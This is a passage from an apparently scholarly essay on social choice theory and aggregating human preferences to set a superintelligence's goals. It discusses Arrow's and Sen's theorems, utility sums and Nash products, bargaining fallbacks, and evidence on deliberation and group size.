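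Using chance helps, but it has serious drawbacks. If a rule uses chance, never lets voters gain by lying, and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, it must draw one voter at random and follow that voter's ballot. If everyone must have the same chance of being drawn, the only such rule is the lottery over the whole human race, which fails the condition about losers. A maximal lottery would instead give A, B and C a one-third chance each, but voters can gain by lying in other maximal lotteries. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying a language model's answers at random might be fair on controversial questions, where any single answer leaves something out. However, a lottery over the future of the world may be held only once, whereas people can ask a chatbot again.

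A designer could also settle for a rule under which lying rarely pays much. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review attempts to train such rules with machine learning, mostly for auctions. Researchers measure a participant's "regret", the most she could have gained by lying:

$$\text{regret}_i = \max_{\hat v_i} u_i(\hat v_i) - u_i(v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is what participant $i$ really wants, $\hat v_i$ is any report she might make, and $u_i$ is how well she does, given what everyone else reports. Training keeps the average regret low, but measuring regret depends on a computer search for profitable lies, and a weak search can miss some. An and Du report that rules that looked safe in training have failed against better searches. People competing over an ASI's goals would have a strong incentive to search hard for such lies.

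### Prude, Lewd and the private sphere

Arrow thought respect for unanimity was "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". In 1970 Sen showed that respecting unanimity can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom.

His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd reads it. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

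Whether a person reads a book seems to be his own business. So Prude should decide whether he or nobody reads it, and he chooses nobody. Lewd should likewise decide whether he or nobody reads it, and he chooses to read it. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd. Each outcome therefore loses to another, in the same kind of circle as A, B and C. Sen proved more generally that no rule that works for every set of preferences can always respect unanimity while giving at least two people the final say over even one private choice each.

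The problem comes from what *Aggregation* calls "nosy" preferences, or preferences about other people's lives. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and neither would object. They agree on giving it to Prude only because Prude wants to keep it from Lewd and Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude reading it.

Sen's result suggests that respect for unanimity, though it seems a mild condition, can be too strong. A lottery doesn't help, because each outcome it might pick violates one of the three principles. Measuring how strongly people feel doesn't help much either, because Prude's right not to read the book offers little protection if it disappears whenever others care enough. The designers could instead make the process ignore nosy preferences about private matters. They couldn't exclude all nosy preferences, because those include wanting nobody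 to learn how to build a bomb and caring whether strangers are treated fairly. Someone would have to decide which matters are private, and the people whose preferences the process counts may disagree about that too.

### Do these theorems rule out democratic alignment?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that human raters prefer. Mishra applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF and argues that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through a democratic process, and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

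His argument from Arrow's theorem is weaker than it seems. Many rules treat every rater equally, and each breaks another of Arrow's conditions. Since no rule is uniquely best, developers have good reason to disclose which one they use. But democracies also use different voting systems, and few people conclude from this that democracy is impossible. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), standard RLHF can produce the same ranking as Borda's points, which satisfy unanimity but violate independence.

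The argument from Sen also has problems. In Mishra's example, two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". The other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets individual rights settle two of the pairs, putting "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist". But the result is a consistent ranking, and it respects the raters' only unanimous preference, for "complicated" over "fascist". Sen's theorem is still true, but it proves only that some sets of preferences produce a clash. A chatbot can also often avoid the clash by giving different users different answers, though an ASI deciding about shared resources often can't.

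Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it "naive" to read Arrow's theorem as showing that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. They point out that in RLHF, unlike in an election, each rater sees only a few of the endless possible answers, the raters may not represent the public, and the aim is to score answers nobody has seen yet. They therefore restate some of the classical conditions with a margin of error. In their version of unanimity, if every person values one answer above another by more than a set amount, the learned scores must differ by more than that amount too.

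Showing that a particular RLHF system fails therefore requires evidence about that system, though none of this makes RLHF faithful. An and Du similarly point out that classical guarantees are usually about the worst case and don't account for how common different preferences are. If three people each rank three options without ties, there are 216 possible combinations, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle all 216, but a rule that fails on those 12 might still serve a real group well.

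However, adding more people may not make cycles disappear. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle somewhere in raters' preferences approaches one as the number of raters grows. This is a mathematical result about preferences in general, not a count of cycles among real people. A cycle among bad answers may also do no harm if one good answer beats them all.

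*Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) offers a more useful way to think about such theorems, which is to work out how much a designer must learn about people's actual preferences before a suitable rule exists. A designer who knows nothing about those preferences needs a single rule that works in every possible case. If she can find out which of several kinds of disagreement she faces, she can use a different rule for each, without excluding anybody's preferences.

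For a single question, she might learn enough from a survey. But an ASI's designers would have to choose a rule for questions nobody has asked yet, without knowing how people will disagree about them. Arrow had a similar reason for requiring a rule to handle every possible set of rankings, so his theorem is more relevant to an ASI than to an ordinary election. The designers can still choose a rule that treats people equally and never overrides a unanimous preference. But if they encounter the three groups and their three futures, they will find no reason in the rankings alone to pick one future over another.

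## How can strengths of preference be compared and combined across people?

The organisers might break the tie between the three groups by also asking how strongly each group feels. Perhaps the C group dreads future B, while the A group hardly cares whether it gets A or B. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), the most commonly accepted way to use such information, in both AI development and the social sciences, is to add up everyone's utilities and choose the option with the largest total. But the organisers first have to know whether a 5 from Alice represents as strong a preference as a 5 from Bob.

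Economists usually measure strength of preference with gambles. Suppose Alice likes A best and C least, and can either have B for certain or gamble on getting A or C. If she finds these equally good when the gamble has a 90% chance of A, then B lies nine tenths of the way from C to A on her scale. We could write her utilities for A, B and C as 10, 9 and 0, but 60, 58 and 40 would describe exactly the same choices. The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Bob's gambles fix his scale in the same way, and neither person's choices reveal how many of Alice's units make one of Bob's. (Most AI training records only which of two answers a rater prefers, so it loses even each person's own scale.)

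Still, we compare people's gains all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He thought we make such judgments by estimating how a person with a particular genetic make-up, education and life experience would value a situation. If the same psychological laws apply to everyone, these estimates can be right or wrong, and they will often be wrong about people whose background is unlike our own. Harsanyi admitted that he might never know whether the admirers of some obscure abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves, but he thought very few political decisions depended on such cases. An ASI's decisions might well depend on them, since those decisions could determine which religions, arts and ways of life survive.

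An ASI could probably estimate people's feelings better than we can, but it would still need to know when two people's gains are the same size. Yew-Kwang Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends such comparisons using a unit from Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. But if Alice perceives finer differences than Bob, the same concert might give her 40 units and him 20. She might gain twice as much happiness, or she might gain the same amount and perceive it in smaller steps. The unit also measures only happiness, and people want many things that would happen after they die, too late to make them happy.

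### Harsanyi's theorem

Philosophers had recommended adding up well-being since at least Bentham, but, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the adding lacked any clear foundation until Harsanyi. His aggregation theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), makes three assumptions. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The group, or an AI acting for it, does the same. Finally, if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group does too, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with a positive weight $a_i$ for each person:

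$$U = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \cdots + a_nu_n$$

To see why, suppose future P gives Alice 1 and Bob 0, Q gives Alice 0 and Bob 1, and R gives them ½ each. A coin toss between P and Q also gives each of them ½ on average, so both are indifferent between the toss and R, and the group must be too. The group values the toss at the average of its values for P and Q, so it must value R at that same average, with no extra credit for R being equal. Applying the same reasoning to other gambles leaves a weighted sum as the only possible formula.

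Anyone who thinks equality matters in itself will object, because the coin toss always leaves somebody with nothing, while R guarantees equality. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that such a person has a principled reason to reject the unanimity assumption, which judges gambles before their outcomes are known. Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that the numbers we get from gambles may not measure how well a person's life is going. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to propose one.

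She accepts, however, that the theorem does not determine the weights. If we multiply Alice's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the group's choices stay the same. We can therefore choose the scales so that every weight is 1. This looks like equal treatment, but the weights are now built into the scales. The original theorem also does not require the weights to stay the same when people's preferences change. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (1994) proved a version for rules that must handle many different sets of preferences and argued that it answered at least one of Sen's major objections.

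An example from an online debate about AI goals shows how hard it is to avoid choosing weights. An AI finds \$100 on the ground and can give it to Alice or Bob. Either gift would make one of them better off and neither worse off, so respect for unanimity doesn't determine who should get it. Suppose the money is worth 2 units on Alice's scale and 3 on Bob's. If the AI gives it to Alice, it acts as if one of her units counts for at least 1.5 of his. If it tosses a coin because it finds the two gifts equally good, it acts as if one of her units counts for exactly 1.5 of his. The weights hardly matter for \$100, but an ASI might be able to collect far more resources than people could ever gather for themselves, and how it shared them out could determine most of the future.

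### Three rules, three answers

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must choose between three futures. If they can't agree, each gets a fallback of 0.

| Future | Alice | Bob | Carol | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

The sum picks X, the product picks Y, and the worst-off rule, which looks only at the lowest number, picks Z.

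Harsanyi's theorem supports using the sum. The sum would also suit someone equally likely to be any of the three people, since X would give her 4 on average and Z only 3. As Harsanyi points out, the sum needs a common unit but no common zero, because adding 100 to all of Alice's numbers would raise every option's total by 100 without changing their order.

John Rawls's theory of justice made the worst-off rule famous. The best defence of the rule is that it never requires the person with least to give something up so that others can have more. To apply it, we have to be able to compare levels across people, because we need to know that Bob at 1 is worse off than Alice at 10. The main objection is that it ignores everyone except the worst-off person. If a fourth future gave Alice and Bob 1,000 each and Carol 2.9, the rule would still pick Z.

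Both rules can be dominated by a utility monster, someone whose numbers are so extreme that they largely determine the result. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant gives two examples in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022). Cookie Monster gets an enormous number of units from every cookie, so the sum rule gives him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch hates everything and can never get more than a minuscule fraction of a unit, so the worst-off rule devotes nearly everything to him. Since each person's scale is a convention, we can turn anybody into either monster by rewriting their numbers, and people who report their own numbers can do this themselves.

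### Putting everyone on the same scale

Range normalisation sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1, which limits how much any one person can sway the sum. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) similarly assume that every rater's scores lie between 0 and 1 when they analyse AI training. If we treat the fallback as the worst outcome, Alice's values for X, Y and Z become 1, 0.5 and 0.3. Bob's become ⅓, 1 and 1, and Carol's become ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The totals are now about 1.67 for X, 2.17 for Y and 2.3 for Z, so the sum picks Z. The worst-off rule switches from Z to Y, because the lowest value in Z is now Alice's 0.3, while the lowest in Y is 0.5.

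This method is attractive because it resembles one person, one vote. Nobody can gain influence by multiplying all their numbers. But it also erases real differences in how much people have at stake. If X would cure Alice of a painful disease while Bob and Carol are arguing about the colour of a bridge, her 10 is the most important number in the table. This matters less if the scale covers every future an ASI could bring about, since most people have something terrible to fear and something wonderful to hope for. But the endpoints may then be very remote. If we add a future worth 100 to Alice, her preference for X over Y shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, even if nobody would ever choose the new future.

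Variance normalisation rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance around their average, which avoids relying on two extremes. It also picks Z in the table, but it can differ greatly from range normalisation. Suppose there are 100 possible futures. Bob loves one of them and is indifferent between the rest, while Carol likes half of them and dislikes the other half. On a scale from 0 to 1, each has a gap of 1 between good futures and bad ones. With equal variances, Bob's gap is about five times as large as Carol's. The case for this is that Bob has only one thing to ask for, and range normalisation would give him much less influence than Carol over the list as a whole.

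However, Bob's advantage depends on how the designers list the options. It would disappear if they replaced his favourite with 99 slightly different versions of itself. An election has a set list of candidates, but someone has to decide how to divide the futures open to an ASI into separate options.

### Nash's product

The product does without a common unit. John Nash proposed it in 1950 for two people who are bargaining, and it extends to any number. If $d_i$ is person $i$'s fallback, the rule looks at options that leave nobody below their fallback and picks the one with the largest value of

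$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)\cdots(u_n - d_n)$$

If we multiply Alice's numbers by 1,000, every product is also multiplied by 1,000, so the order stays the same. If everyone's scale instead runs from 0 to 1, the products are about 0.11, 0.33 and 0.30, and Y still wins.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. It must never choose an option when another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. If two bargainers are in exactly the same position, they must gain equally. The choice must stay the same if a person's scale changes, or if an option that the rule didn't choose is removed.

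Garrabrant also defends the product on the grounds that, if people can choose lotteries and everyone can gain at once, some choice of scales makes the sum and the worst-off rule both agree with it. In our example, the lottery with the largest product gives Y a three-in-four chance and Z a one-in-four chance. Its expected gains are 4.5 for Alice, 3 for Bob and 2.25 for Carol. If we divide each person's utilities by that person's expected gain, the lottery gives everyone 1, and the utilities for X, Y and Z each add up to 3. No option has a total above 3, so the lottery maximises the sum. It is also best under the worst-off rule, because giving all three people more than 1 would require a total above 3.

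Because the product ignores the scale on which each person's utility is measured, it also ignores real differences in how much people gain. Suppose Alice and Bob must divide some tokens that are worth far more to Bob. If each person's utility rises evenly with the number of tokens, the product gives them half each, however large the difference. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that Bob should take all the tokens and that the two should divide some money fairly. This works when they have something like money to trade, but it is harder to see what payment would settle a disagreement over whether an ASI may create new kinds of minds.

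An AI that maximized the product of people's gains would also have odd preferences about chance. Future P gave Alice 1 and Bob 0, and Q did the reverse, so each has a product of 0. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected gain of ½, and the product of those is ¼. The AI would therefore prefer the toss to either of its results. After each toss it would want to toss again, so it would never act unless it had committed to accepting the first result. An agent that ranks gambles by expected utility can't have such preferences, which is why Harsanyi's theorem excludes the product. Designers who wanted to use the product would have to apply it once, to choose a whole plan, and then make the AI keep to that plan.

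Ruthenis proposes the product for what he calls egalitarian agglomeration. He hopes that people's most abstract values will turn out to be the same, and he would multiply their utility functions if they don't, because adding them would be sensitive to utility monsters. He explains that the product in effect maximises the expected utility of a randomly chosen human. But that is a description of the sum, since a randomly chosen person's expected utility is the total divided by the number of people. The product maximises the average logarithm of people's gains:

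$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(u_i - d_i)$$

A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever a gain doubles, so raising Bob from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising Alice from 10 to 20. Halpern and colleagues compare an AI answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both answers are worth 2 on average, but the product favours the first. Ruthenis wants to spread utility evenly, so the product fits his purpose better than his explanation does. In the table, following his explanation would lead to X, and following the formula would lead to Y.

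### The power to walk away

Changing the scales doesn't affect which option has the highest product, but changing the fallback can. Suppose Alice controls the company that is about to build the first ASI, and could get 4.5 without the others' agreement. She would gain 5.5 from X and only 0.5 from Y, and Z would leave her worse off than no deal. The product is now 5.5 for X and 3 for Y, so X wins and Bob and Carol get 1 each, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

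Alice could get the same result by making a threat. Suppose her own fallback is still 0, but she can ensure that Bob and Carol each end up at −3 if the talks fail. Measured from these fallbacks, the products are 160 for X, 150 for Y and 108 for Z, so X wins again. Bargaining between simulated delegates inside an ASI would have the same weakness. It would also favour people who wish others harm, since they can demand something in return for giving up that wish.

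People in weak positions can lose out even when nobody threatens them. Suppose a rich person and a poor person must agree on how to divide \$100, or get nothing. Each extra dollar is worth the same to the rich person. The poor person needs the first few dollars most, so let her utility be the square root of the amount she receives. The product of their utilities is largest when the rich person gets about \$67 and she gets about \$33. She gets less because she needs the money more and would rather take a small certain sum than risk getting nothing.

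For an ASI, somebody would have to decide what "no agreement" means. The designers could use the world as it was on some past date, so that later threats didn't count, but a billionaire's fallback would then include her billions. They could instead make the fallback an equal share of the world's resources for everyone. That would give the poor a much stronger bargaining position, but it would also settle in advance one of the main questions the process was supposed to answer.

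With billions of people, there may be no future that everyone prefers to the fallback. A man who wants humanity to die out might see every good future as a loss, and Nash's rule would then exclude them all. Multiplying the losses in with the gains wouldn't solve this, because two people's losses would multiply to a positive number. The designers could leave the man out, or lower his fallback until he had something to gain, but either way they would be deciding how much his preferences count.

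Designers therefore have to supply something under each rule that they can't infer from people's preferences. The sum requires a common unit, the worst-off rule requires comparable levels, and the product requires a fallback. For an ASI that a few people control, the fallback is the most dangerous of these to get wrong, because the people who set it are likely to be those who could most easily do without an agreement.

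### When people expect different things

So far, everyone has agreed about the odds. When they don't, a unanimous preference can be a poor guide. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, mentions the case of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Suppose winning is worth 10 to either side and losing is worth −20, and each side gives itself an 80% chance of winning. Each then expects to gain 4. But one side must lose if the other wins, so their results add up to −10 whatever the true odds are.

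Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his main example, a proposed bridge would connect a poor, traditional country to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and want the bridge for a little convenience, which is all they expect it to bring. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge if the people agree, and they do. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no good reason to build it, because each group supports the bridge in the hope of an outcome the other fears.

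Disagreement about the odds undermines Harsanyi's theorem, which treats them as given. Suppose people differ in both their beliefs and their desires, and the group must have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Mongin describes a theorem showing that, under some technical conditions, always respecting unanimity leads either to a contradiction or to a kind of dictatorship, in which the group adopts one member's probabilities or one member's utilities.

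Mongin considers respecting unanimity only when people agree on both the likelihoods and the values behind their preference. That would avoid the theorem, but he finds it unconvincing, because people can agree about a likelihood and all be wrong. For example, two people might each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn was odd or even. If both drew white, each assumes that the other probably drew black, so both answer "odd". The observer knows that only someone who drew white would give that answer, and concludes that two white balls were drawn, which is an even number.

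An ASI that questioned billions of people separately would often be in the observer's position. If it knew why they all preferred something, it might have good grounds to do the opposite. So the second condition of faithfulness, never overriding a preference that everyone shares, is too strong when the preference depends on a prediction. But relaxing this condition is risky, because an ASI or its owners could then dismiss any inconvenient agreement as a mistake about the facts.

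The AI researcher Andrew Critch kept the condition instead. In 2017 he worked out what an AI must do if its plan is to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan looks better to one person and at least as good to everyone else, when each of them judges by their own beliefs. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that a new energy source will work, Bob thinks there is a 10% chance, and they start with equal weights. A plan says what the AI will do in each case. Alice cares mostly about what it will do if the energy source works, and Bob about what it will do if it fails. Both therefore do better, by their own lights, if the AI promises to favour Alice in the first case and Bob in the second. In general, once the AI has observed $s$, it must maximise

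$$a_1P_1(s)\,u_1 + a_2P_2(s)\,u_2$$

where $P_1(s)$ and $P_2(s)$ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to $s$ beforehand. If the energy source works, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. If she wins a second bet at the same odds, it becomes 81 times his.

Over many observations, nearly all the weight would go to the people whose predictions came true. Someone who grew up under a government that lied to her about the world would lose almost all her say. According to the mathematics, she would have agreed to this in advance because she expected to be right, which is the same kind of agreement as the one between the two sides that went to war.

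The designers could instead give the ASI fixed weights and have it use its own best estimate of the odds for everyone. Some people, and at the outset perhaps everyone, would then expect to do worse than under Critch's plan. Mongin's argument gives the designers a good reason to accept this when people disagree about an energy source. The argument is much harder to apply when people disagree about whether there is an afterlife, because what they want for this world may depend on the answer, and the ASI may have no evidence that both sides would accept.

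## What can a small group do that a whole population cannot?

The rules described so far start from rankings or numbers that people have already submitted. People in a small group can also talk to one another. Ruthenis remarked that a small group of researchers might be able to solve preference agglomeration. He gave no reasons, and he may only have meant that a small team could invent a method for everyone else. But his remark can also be read as saying that a small group could combine its own members' preferences faithfully, and there is a good case for that.

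Suppose twelve people face the three futures from earlier, with four people in each of the three groups. If they meet, someone can ask the C group why it prefers fast change (A) to a few careful improvements (B). One of its members might say she fears that a "careful" ASI would leave a committee in charge of it permanently. The others could then offer an option that no rule for counting the original ballots could have found, a version of B in which the ASI's powers lapse after ten years. If the C group ranks the new B second, it beats both A and C by eight votes to four, which ends the cycle.

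A small group can also test what people say. If Bob claims he would rather have no agreement than accept the ten-year limit, someone who knows him may doubt it and offer a trade to find out. When someone reads out a summary of the agreement, anyone can object that it isn't what she meant. These checks help with several conditions of faithfulness because they correct errors in the record, make trickery harder, and let the losers see that the others understood them.

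### Why conversation doesn't grow

If twelve people each speak to the group for ten minutes, they need two hours. A million people would need about 19 years without a break, and eight billion would need about 150,000 years. The number of pairs who might need to understand each other rises even faster, from 66 among twelve people to about 500 billion among a million.

The million people could instead meet in groups of ten, with each group sending a delegate to another group of ten, and so on. In the sixth round, after only ten hours of talk in total, a single group would decide for everyone. But six people can outvote the rest of their group, so $6^6 = 46{,}656$ people in the right places, less than 5% of the population, could control the result. Anyone who thought the final summary had missed her point would be five delegates away from the people who wrote it. A language model could hold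 a million conversations at once, but people would be talking to the model rather than to each other.

A group may start to lose the advantages of being small at only ten members. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, put 150 students into ten groups of five and ten groups of ten to discuss a case of plagiarism for about 20 minutes. Each student ranked 13 issues by importance before the discussion, then ranked them again afterwards according to what the group had said and agreed. In groups of five, people's accounts matched those of the members they had talked with most, and the most talkative member had no special influence. In groups of ten, their accounts matched the most talkative member's, and it no longer mattered whom they had talked with. So in a group of ten, one talkative member can determine what everyone remembers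 agreeing to, and a veto over bad summaries does little good if the members all remember the discussion in the same wrong way.

### The price of a veto

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose before she knew which side of future votes she would be on. Any rule imposes two kinds of cost on her. External costs are what she expects to lose when others' decisions go against her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort she spends on reaching agreement. If $k$ people out of $N$ must agree, she wants the value of $k$ that minimises

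$$C(k) + D(k)$$

where $C$ is the external cost and $D$ the decision-making cost. $C$ falls as $k$ rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, because she can then block anything that would harm her. $D$ rises, and does so steeply near the end. If a plan needs 80 votes out of 100 and one person demands an outrageous price for his, the others can look for another supporter. If it needs all 100, they can't replace him, and everyone has a reason to hold out for as much of the benefit as possible. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock say that a small group may reach unanimity fairly cheaply, but that in a large one the costs of such bargaining "might approach infinity".

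Some invented numbers show how the balance works:

| Votes needed out of 100 | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 80 | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

She would choose the 80-vote rule. But if a bad decision did a hundred times as much harm, the totals would be 4,005, 1,512 and 200, and she would insist on unanimity. Choosing an ASI's goals is about as high-stakes as a decision can be, so this reasoning gives everyone grounds to demand a veto. Twelve people might manage to decide unanimously, but eight billion couldn't, because a single refusal would block the decision.

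Buchanan and Tullock saw a similar trap in divided societies, where people fear each other's decisions too much to accept majority rule and disagree too much to reach unanimity. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they advised deciding fewer things collectively and making each decision in the smallest political unit that contains most of its effects. People who disliked one unit's decisions could then move to another. This supports leaving many choices out of an ASI's hands. It doesn't help with the choices an ASI would still make, because those would affect everyone and nobody could move away from them.

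Their defence of majority rule also depends on people voting repeatedly. As *The Rule of Unanimity* explains, a person can accept losing some votes because she expects to win others. If an ASI's goals are chosen once and for all, those who lose that vote get no later chance to win.

A veto protects people less well than this theory suggests. It lets a person block changes that would harm her, but it also lets a stranger block changes she desperately needs. If an ASI could cure her disease and one person out of eight billion vetoed it, she would stay sick. The political scientist Douglas Rae argues more generally in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that everyone is vulnerable to the authority of others under any decision rule.

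Experiments support part of the theory. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, had 101 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three or £50 in groups of seven. They worked at separate computers, and whenever a proposal failed, the money shrank by half. These are the shares of first-round proposals that passed:

| Rule | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
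|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Agreement was harder in larger groups and under unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock expected. They also expected unanimity to hinder agreement more as groups grew, but here it lowered the pass rate by 14 points in groups of three and by only 8 in groups of seven.

This result is mildly encouraging for unanimity, but only in groups this small. The 67% pass rate in the groups of seven is what we would expect if each of the other six members independently accepted a proposal about 94% of the time. At the same acceptance rate, a group of 100 would pass about one proposal in 740. Real votes aren't independent, and proposers would probably make better offers if they kept failing, but a large enough group will still rarely agree unanimously, even if its members are very agreeable.

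When people don't know how much there will be to divide, majority rule can produce inefficiencies that unanimity avoids in theory, and *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) reports laboratory evidence for this. Nobody knows how much an ASI will make available, so a controlling group small enough to reach unanimity might have reason to prefer that rule.

### Does discussion help?

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time to learn about an issue. Organisers interview a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then spend a weekend together, alternating between small moderated discussions and sessions in which they question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the interview questions again.

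*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine of these polls to test whether discussion makes majority cycles less likely. The polls covered 13 issues, including Texas electricity supply, the British monarchy and the future of an airport in New Haven. The score for each issue was the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. Before the new version of B came up, our twelve people would score two thirds, the lowest possible score with three options and no ties.

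Discussion can raise this score without making people want the same thing. People discussing energy might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas lies in between. They may still disagree about which is best but now agree that the choice is between cost and cleanliness. Someone who likes coal most will then tend to like wind least, which makes a cycle less likely.

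The score rose by about 10 percentage points on average, and by more among participants who ended up knowing the most. On eight of the 13 issues, a different option won the majority vote afterwards. But agreement on people's first choice rose in only four cases, so List and colleagues conclude that the discussions mostly clarified what people disagreed about.

This encouraging result has limits. Fishkin co-wrote the paper, though enthusiasm for the method seems unlikely to explain such a detailed pattern. The gains came entirely from the ten less prominent issues, and the average score didn't rise on the three that the public had already argued about. Even on the seven least familiar issues, it rose only from 49% to about 63%, leaving more than a third of participants off the common line. People will probably have argued a great deal about an ASI's goals before anyone has to choose them,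 so a weekend of discussion may not add much.

Discussion can also make people's views worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls one such effect group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way become more extreme after talking together. Sunstein (2009) describes small groups of French citizens who liked their president and mildly distrusted American foreign aid. After discussing both subjects, they liked him considerably more and distrusted the United States far more. This happens partly because once a group starts to move in one direction, its members become more reluctant to mention facts that count against the emerging view (Sunstein, 2000). The group may then reach a unanimous decision without hearing facts that several members know.

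Deliberation doesn't inevitably distort people's views, however. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. It tested whether members' views grew more alike, moved towards the nearer extreme, or moved towards the initial views of men, richer people or better-educated people. It found none of these effects to be strong or routine. Fishkin was again an author, but *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) reached a similarly favourable conclusion from a large randomised experiment.

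The French groups and the deliberative polls differ in ways that matter for an ASI. A deliberative poll mixes people with different views, gives them balanced information and has a moderator stop anyone from dominating. Participants finish by filling in a questionnaire, so they don't have to agree on anything. A company's leaders usually share much of their outlook before they start, and nobody neutral chairs their meetings. If they have to agree on one set of goals, doubters come under more pressure to give way. The evidence that discussion can avoid conformity and polarisation therefore comes from conditions that a controlling group would have to create on purpose.

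### Faithful to members, or to everyone else?

Suppose twelve company directors discuss an ASI's goals with perfect honesty, listen to each other, correct every misleading summary, and agree unanimously that the ASI should make them rulers of the world. Their decision fully reflects their own preferences but ignores everyone else's. Good discussion therefore can't show that a group speaks for people outside it, because that depends on how its members were chosen.

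Random selection helps because a person's chance of being chosen doesn't depend on her views, wealth or ambition. If 60% of the population prefers one option, a majority of a random group of 500 will almost certainly prefer it too, but in a random group of twelve that happens only about two thirds of the time. So the group has to be far larger than the five or so people who can hold a real conversation, which is why deliberative polls divide their samples into small groups for discussion and then count individual answers.

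Even a group of 500 people drawn at random from the whole world has a 61% chance of including nobody from a community that makes up one person in a thousand, or about eight million people. Some of those invited will also decline, and those who accept may differ from those who don't.

The members also change as they learn. In 2004 British Columbia gathered 160 citizens, nearly all drawn at random from its electoral districts, to consider a new voting system. After months of study they backed a new system by 146 votes to 7. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed, and in a second referendum in 2009, 39% did. An Irish citizens' assembly voted more like the public. In 2017, 64% of its voting members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the following year 66% of voters repealed the constitutional ban, though the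 questions in the two votes were different.

The British Columbia assembly may have been faithful despite the gap, if its members supported what most other citizens would have wanted after the same months of study. But those citizens hadn't done that study, and the law would still bind them. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, start from the principle that important decisions in a democracy depend on the views of the people they bind. By that standard, a random group can make a strong recommendation, but everyone else still needs some way to accept or reject it.

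The leaders of an AI company have less claim to speak for humanity than a random group does. They hold their positions because they founded the company, raised money or impressed the people who appointed them, which gives us no reason to think their preferences resemble other people's. Nobody outside the company chose them to decide humanity's future. Elected officials have a better claim, but only to speak for their own citizens, and even the United States has only about 4% of the world's population.

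### A group that has to keep up appearances

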